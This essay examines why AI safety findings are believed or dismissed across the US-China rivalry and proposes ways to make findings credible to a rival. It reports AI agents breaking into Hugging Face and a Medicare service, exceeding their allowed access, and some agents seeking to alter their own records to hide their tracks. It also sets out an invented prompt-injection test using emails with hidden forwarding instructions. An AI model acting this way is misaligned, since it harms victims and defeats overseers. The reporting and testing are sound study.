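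Zhang attributed the anger partly to disappointment. She argued that Chinese technologists had grown up believing they shared technological hopes and business sense with their American counterparts, and were now finding that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, she had explained Amodei's views to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. He found it almost implausible that someone could want export controls simply because they believed in democracy and in powerful AI. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing look to company finances and polls for an explanation, and so miss how sincerely some Americans hold these beliefs.

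The essay's claims about China could be sincere and still false, but sincerity would affect how much to discount them because of their source. A salesman exaggerates whatever helps his company, whereas a sincere alarmist may publish findings that hurt it, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its own models' break-ins.

### Beijing's demand and its own warnings

Chinese state commentators set out their main objection to Anthropic two weeks before Amodei's essay. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on the company. ChinaTalk read the attack as an authoritative guide to Beijing's views. The writer described Anthropic as a tool of Washington's AI arms race and said the greatest danger was that the company sincerely believed its own safety standards were the world's and never doubted itself.

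According to the commentary, genuine safety threats had to be distinguished from technological competition, and the United States had labelled Chinese models a safety threat because they were cheaper and more open. By this reasoning, an American company that wrote the rules would always classify its competitors as "unsafe", so both countries needed a scientific definition that each could accept.

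The demand is reasonable, and it fits the earlier disputes. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had used CAISI's measurements of DeepSeek to pass judgment on "adversary AI", and the quarrel over distillation mixed commercial complaints with security ones. But both sides share the weakness, since Chinese state media had just presented an American security failure as a victory for a Chinese product. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, so the two sides could sign the same definition and still understand it differently.

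The commentary did not say that AI was harmless, and other Chinese institutions have been more explicit about the danger. Lee (2026) gives several examples in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for an American think tank that studies technological competition with China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, recognises in its latest AI governance framework that people could lose control of AI systems and that AI could contribute to biological dangers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has defined "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and some Chinese academics have joined international statements on extinction risk. Lee judged that these researchers have far less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

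In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown.

On a visit to Washington later that month, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said AI must stay under human control, and Lee asked whose control he meant. Still, the internet regulator's framework recognises loss of control, one of the main dangers in Amodei's essay, which state media called a Cold War script.

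Chinese companies publish much less about their own failures than American companies do. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks without releasing the results. As a result, Chinese newspaper readers mostly learn about American models that go wrong, and could reasonably but mistakenly infer that Chinese models do not.

### Trump and the "SICK conspiracy"

Amodei's essay was partly meant to persuade President Donald Trump, but he was no more receptive. On Sunday 13 September he called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", although he also spoke of putting guardrails in place. By Monday he was calling efforts to restrain AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was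 "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's essay as a plan to hold China back, while President Trump rejected its main proposal as a gift to China. Amodei had tried to head off the American objection by limiting the proposed slowdown to the size of the American lead and keeping the chip controls. These terms did not persuade Trump, and they gave Beijing its best argument against the essay.

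Trump also questioned his opponents' motives. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Under the theory of motivated sources, a businessman who asks for limits on his own business is usually more credible than one who asks for freedom, but only if the limits would hurt him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A leader who slows everyone down equally keeps the lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, both competitors of Anthropic, nevertheless responded favourably.

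Jacob Coxon was harder to accuse of self-interest, because he had given up a well-paid job at Anthropic to speak out and his accusations included the company he had left. He resigned on 8 September, four days before the essay, and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he added that many of the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt". His resignation does not prove that his colleagues were right.

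Republican leaders did not fully agree. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Unlike Trump on that Monday, he accepted that AI needed guardrails to stop it running out of control, as long as the United States kept its edge over China. Senator Ted Budd, also a Republican, had already objected when the administration paused CAISI's public reports. Republicans disagreed mainly about how much restraint the country could exercise while competing with China, and less about whether AI was dangerous.

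The public was also more worried than the president. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats are less than half of adults, so that majority must have included some Republicans or independents. As with TikTok, though, Trump's position could move the parties apart. If Republicans follow him on AI, their worry should fall after September 2026 while Democrats' worry holds steady or rises. If direct experience of AI, for instance at work, matters more than Trump's position, opinion in the two parties should move together.

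Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. According to Lee, they agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump said before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

### Why Beijing accepted one warning and rejected the other

The two warnings differed in several ways at once, so their reception cannot serve as a clean experiment on any one of them.

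| | Reports on the Hugging Face incident | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Agents broke into a company in July 2026 | Agents could do far greater damage within 6 to 12 months |
| Open to checking | Independent investigation, confirmation by the victim | The incident, but not the forecast |
| Publisher's interest | OpenAI embarrassed itself | Anthropic competes with Chinese models |
| Demand concerning China | None | Keep chips and chipmaking tools out |
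| Reception in China | Sober reporting, some boasting about GLM-5.2 | Official condemnation, anger among engineers |

The essay's policy demands best explain the contrast. The strongest evidence is a Global Times article of 14 September, in which the same reporter accepted the American disclosures and rejected the essay's passages on China. Differences of culture or political system can't explain why one reporter treated the two differently. The essay was also a forecast, and readers are right to believe a forecast less than a documented event. But Beijing's officials objected to the chip controls and the rivalry, not to the forecast of 6 to 12 months.

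Chinese officials mostly objected to the remedy without denying the problem, so "solution aversion", the tendency to deny a problem because one dislikes its solution, does not describe them well. The term fits some of the commenters on Liu's post better, and it fits Trump best, since he called the danger itself a hoax while objecting that regulation would hurt the United States.

Reputation may also have mattered. Zhang reported that people in China viewed Coxon's resignation sceptically and from a distance, although the posts that Mok reproduced make no demand about China. Readers may have associated Coxon with the company he was criticising. If so, attaching a demand to one warning can make people less likely to believe later warnings from the same source, even after the demand is dropped.

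*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article by Lily Kuo carried in The Straits Times, offers a cultural explanation. It says that warnings of an AI apocalypse feel remote and Western to many people in China, whose culture is more inclined to see AI as part of nature. Culture may influence which danger people think of first. Liu, for example, feared a few companies monopolising AI more than a machine escaping. But Chinese culture is a poor explanation for rejecting the risk altogether, given the internet regulator's framework, Zhou's commentaries and Trump's dismissal of the same warnings. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 models, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, and Import AI (2025) reported that its findings closely resembled those of Western laboratories. Jack Clark, who writes that newsletter, co-founded Anthropic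 and has an interest in showing that the two countries share the company's worries, but the Chinese study is public.

Kuo also described confidence that the Chinese state could stop a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Lee argued that China mainly debates how to spread AI quickly without weakening the Party's control, whereas Americans debate how to balance speed and safety. This explains why Chen Yixin could list six risks without proposing a slowdown, but it doesn't explain the charge of a Cold War plot. The confidence may also be misplaced. Pulling the plug might work for a model in a Chinese data centre, but OpenAI's agents ran in the United States and attacked a company that had no control over them. Trump showed similar confidence when he claimed that a strong president was guardrail enough.

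Every side had commercial interests. Chinese open models compete with Claude, DeepSeek employs Liu, and Zhou sells security software. These interests probably influenced which details each side emphasised, such as the role of GLM-5.2. They explain the official response less well, because China's ministries would have objected to chip controls whoever proposed them. Business interests also did not divide neatly by country. In July almost 200 American technology companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

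On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states such as China must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the new essay barely mentioned international coordination. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown limited to the lead would end too soon, and a longer one would need Beijing's agreement.

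## Ways of making a finding credible to a rival

Any slowdown that China and the United States agreed on would require specialists in each country to believe some of the other country's findings. Publishers usually can't remove their motives, but they can reduce how much a reader has to take on trust. Most ways of doing this are older than AI, and each requires the publisher to give something up.

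### Evidence a hostile expert can rerun

When an engineer can repeat a test, the publisher's motive matters much less, as it did with the iPhone flaws that Kaspersky reported. Repeating a test of an AI model takes more than a list of prompts, because scores change with details that press releases leave out. A sceptic would need:

- the exact model, which for an open-weight model means a fingerprint of the parameter file
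- the software and settings, including any instructions or filters around the model
- the questions, and how many times the model attempted each one
- the scoring rules and the model's full answers, so that someone else can grade them again
- results for comparable models from other countries, including the publisher's own, under the same conditions

A laboratory has good reason to withhold material that would help attackers, such as working attack code for a flaw that nobody has fixed, wording that defeats many companies' safeguards, and questions about making pathogens. It can still demonstrate a weakness harmlessly, for example by getting an AI agent to send out a marked test file instead of a password.

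Secret benchmark questions are a harder case, because publishing them spoils the test. Cryptographers have a partial answer called a commitment. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 secret questions. Before testing, it adds random characters to each question, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the wording, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. After testing, it does the same with the scored answers. A rival laboratory then picks 50 questions at random. The first laboratory hands over those questions and answers, including the random characters, and the rival checks them against the fingerprints and reruns the model on the questions.

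If the first laboratory had misreported its results on 100 of the 1,000 questions, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. If it had misreported only ten, the chance would be about 60%. The method is therefore likely to expose an invented headline result but often misses small adjustments. Each check also uses up 50 questions, and the rival still has to judge whether the questions were fair.

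Rivals also have unequal access to the models they need to rerun each other's tests. American laboratories can download most of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese laboratories can't download Claude. An engineer in Hangzhou can therefore check much of what CAISI publishes about DeepSeek but almost nothing that Anthropic publishes about Claude.

### Failures that companies report themselves

When outsiders can't rerun the tests behind a claim, the best substitute is an admission against interest. Such admissions often come with reassurances, which are less credible. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The admission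 embarrassed the company, but the claim about patients' records protected it, so a careful reader would want someone else to confirm that claim.

Outside investigators can make a finding credible to a rival if the company lets them in. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face break-in. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings were unflattering to OpenAI. According to ChinaTalk, they concluded that at least a fifth of the agents had been interested in tampering with their own records to cover their tracks.

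Some readers wanted more than six days. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms for access" and called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. METR, which employs two of the investigators, has also asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outsiders should establish facts such as which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first one could supply basic facts sooner.

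A reader in Beijing might have a different doubt. METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, are American groups founded out of concern about dangerous AI. They had little reason to protect OpenAI, but they may have been inclined to see a loss of control. A Chinese investigator on the team would have answered that objection, but OpenAI would have had to show its systems to a national of the country it competes with most closely.

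Chinese companies have not matched these disclosures. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, although others later joined a domestic pledge. A company risks much less by pledging what it intends to do than by reporting what went wrong.

METR and OpenAI also published Chinese translations of their reports on the break-in on the same day as the English versions. With a translation, readers don't have to depend on a newspaper's summary, and the publisher can choose its own terms, which matters for an ambiguous word such as *anquan* (safety or security). When the commentary channel Yuyuan Tantian attacked Anthropic in August, the American newsletter Sinocism translated the word as "security" in several places where ChinaTalk preferred "safety". An English reader would have understood the first version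 as a complaint about national defence and the second as a complaint about AI risk.

Translation takes little effort, and it may have helped *Science and Technology Daily* report the break-in soberly, though nobody has shown that its reporters used the Chinese texts. Other outlets still credited a Chinese model with the rescue.

### The seismic stations of 1986

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration opposed a ban on nuclear tests, arguing in part that the Soviet Union could hide small underground explosions. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but American officials dismissed the move as propaganda. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July, American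 seismologists had instruments running near Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site.

American officials had reason to doubt both partners, since the NRDC wanted a test ban and the Soviet government wanted credit for its moratorium. But a seismometer records ground movement in the same way whoever owns it, and scientists from both countries could study the recordings. The recordings showed that seismic waves travel very efficiently through the old, hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan, so monitors could detect smaller explosions there than sceptics had assumed. The finding also mattered for an American accusation that Moscow had tested above an agreed 150-kiloton limit. Nevada's rock absorbs more of the signal, so a formula based on Nevada tests would overstate the size of a Soviet explosion.

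The monitoring arrangement had a large gap. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to turn off their instruments during the explosions.

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified the treaty containing the 150-kiloton limit, with new verification rules. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for arms control probably contributed more to this than the NRDC did. Still, the NRDC's project had disproved the common American assumption that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign instruments near a test site.

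### Joint work on AI

AI has no equivalent of the seismometer, because no instrument outside a data centre can measure what the models inside can do. Joint projects therefore depend on models that their makers share, or on summaries of published research. The table lists the four main projects.

| Project | Who took part | What they agreed or produced | Did anyone change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
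| Joint tests by national AI institutes, since 2024 | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China | Shared tests of the same models in several languages | Institutes refined their testing methods |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | About 100 experts led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers named by some 30 countries, including China | A summary of the evidence, with no policy recommendations | No clear case |
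| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Senior Western and Chinese scientists, acting as individuals | "Red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval | Perhaps some Chinese laboratories |
| UN scientific panel on AI, since 2026 | 40 experts from around the world, acting as individuals | A mandate for yearly assessments that don't prescribe policy | Too early to tell |

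The joint tests come closest to the NRDC's project because the participants measure something together. In the first exercise, institutes ran the same tests on the same open-weight model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise tested whether AI agents would leak private data or assist fraud, in languages that included Mandarin, Farsi, Hindi and Kiswahili. Singapore, not China, supplied the Chinese speakers. NIST reports that the group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions. The list could help a Chinese laboratory follow the same methods, but the network can't vouch for a result in Beijing while China isn't a member.

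The International AI Safety Report has Chinese participation. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, two weeks before an international summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain still declined to sign the summit's fairly general declaration. Washington also reportedly withheld its endorsement from the 2026 edition. The report can show a sceptical engineer that Chinese and American experts accept the same evidence on a given point, but it contains no new tests, and its authors have no access to companies' internal records.

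The scientists' dialogues produced the most specific wording. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants wanted a red line against AI systems that could carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety framework later used the term "red lines" too, possibly because of the dialogues, though the phrase was already common. The Hugging Face break-in came close to the line on cyberattacks, but the meeting's statement did not require anyone to respond.

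Governments are most divided about the UN panel. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. By contrast, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Coming from the panel might therefore make a finding more credible in Beijing and less credible in Washington.

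Private meetings are harder to assess. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They have discussed military AI, among other subjects. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The meetings may have helped lead to this statement, but both governments already intended to keep that control, so they gave up very little by agreeing.

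### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began with one meeting in May 2024 and then stopped. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considered the gap of more than two years remarkable and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

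On 20 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quoted him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had counted the talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

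At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but they gave the dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentioned only AI. The difference may be harmless, since Trump dislikes the older term, but it could also leave room for argument over whether an incident with an ordinary model counts.

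Chinese state commentators had more detailed ideas about what the channel should do. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the China-US AI Dialogue in November Discuss?"), Yuyuan Tantian said the two sides first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would follow if one side failed to report. It reasoned that nobody could learn how the risks develop without a record of reported cases. Yuyuan Tantian had attacked Anthropic weeks earlier, but it was now treating escaping models as an ordinary subject for negotiation.

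Bessent described the purpose in similar terms on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that either side could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The governments also planned to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Sharing test methods could add more credibility than the alerts, because Chinese specialists would know how the Americans had reached a result.

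Progress after that was slow. On 17 November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Two days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next session was due in November, but on the 24th the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described it as upcoming. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

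A rival would be especially likely to distrust an alert sent through this channel because of its source. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, and Washington told Beijing that they had escaped from a test. An American agency that had attacked the company on purpose would send the same message. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Washington could make its alert more believable by sending the agents' server addresses, the times of their actions and a way to block them. It would have to reveal some information about an American company's systems, quickly and perhaps against the company's wishes.

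In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Such channels can still fail when they are needed. China cancelled the agreement's meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023 the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call about the Chinese balloon that American forces had just shot down.

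### Keeping the policy demand out of the finding

Beijing objected mostly to the chip policy in Amodei's essay, not to his account of the danger. This is a practical reason to publish a finding without calling for measures against the rival. Readers then have only the finding to dispute, and officials can accept it without seeming to accept the measures. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both take this approach.

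The gain in credibility from leaving policy positions out of a technical report may be small, as it was in the larger experiments on climate messages, and a hostile reader can usually guess what a publisher wants. Readers in Beijing would remember Anthropic's position on chips even if a technical report didn't mention it.

Critics can also object that a report with no policy recommendation hides its author's view. This objection is serious because readers need to know the motive behind a finding to discount it properly, and a policy demand that appears a month later makes the earlier silence look like a trick. Publishers can answer this objection by declaring their interest in the finding and putting the policy argument in a separate, signed document that the report links to.

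Leaving recommendations out of a safety report can also delay protection, because people who learn of a danger but not what to do about it may do nothing, or wait for a second report while the danger grows. But a report can include advice that protects the reader and leave demands on the rival for later. CISA told hospitals to disconnect the Contec monitor, and a hospital in Shanghai could follow that advice as easily as one in Chicago. A call for a ban on Contec's products could have waited. This separation doesn't work when the only effective protection is something the rival must do, as Amodei believes is true of an AI slowdown. He could hardly have warned that AI was moving too fast without asking anyone to slow down, though he could have called for chip controls later.

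### One finding written in two ways

This example is invented. A government's AI Testing Office examines Lantern-3, an open-weight model made by Heron, a company in a rival country. The Office gives the model an email account and 200 messages, each containing a hidden instruction to forward a marked test file to a stranger. It then gives the same messages to three other models. The last column is a 95% margin of error.

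| Model | Made in | How the Office ran it | Obeyed | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern-3 | Rival country | Downloaded, no filters | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24–37% |
| Osprey | Third country | Downloaded, no filters | 66 of 200 (33%) | 27–40% |
| Marten | Office's own country | Downloaded, no filters | 36 of 200 (18%) | 13–24% |
| Beacon | Office's own country | Maker's service, with filters | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1–5% |

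The Office's press team could announce the results like this:

> Foreign AI opens your inbox to hackers
>
> Government tests have confirmed that Lantern-3, from a company in a hostile country, is 15 times more likely than trusted domestic AI to obey hackers. The weakness gives Heron's government a way into Lantern-3 users' email. Businesses should switch to domestic models at once. For security reasons, the Office cannot release its test materials.

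Its engineers could write this instead:

> Lantern-3 followed hidden instructions in 60 of 200 test emails (30%), forwarding the test file each time. Osprey did about as badly, and Marten followed the instructions 36 times. Beacon followed them four times, but its maker runs it behind filters that the Office could not switch off, so its result is not comparable with the others. The Office has published the fingerprint of the Lantern-3 file it tested, its software and settings, 160 of the emails and every model's replies to them. It is withholding the other 40 emails for six months because their wording also works against products that their makers have not yet fixed, but it has published their fingerprints. The test does not show why the weakness exists. The Office did not look for a backdoor and makes no claim about one. Heron saw these results 60 days ago and disputes the scoring of seven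 emails. If Heron is right about all seven, the figure is 53 of 200, or 26.5%. Its full reply follows this notice. Users can reduce the risk now by having a person approve each email that the model sends. The Office belongs to a government that restricts Heron's products and buys Beacon. Its advice on purchasing is in a separate paper.

The press team's "15 times" is correct arithmetic, since 30% is 15 times 2%. But it compares a model without filters to one behind filters, and leaves out Osprey, which did no better than Lantern-3. The test doesn't support the claim about Heron's government, and an engineer who noticed that would have some excuse for ignoring the rest.

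The engineers' version would probably get less attention, and it would be less useful to a minister looking for a reason to ban Heron. It also gives Heron 60 days to prepare its publicity. A sceptic in Heron's country could still ask why the Office tested email and not a task Beacon does badly. But she could download Lantern-3, run the 160 emails, and then try them on any domestic model the Office left out.
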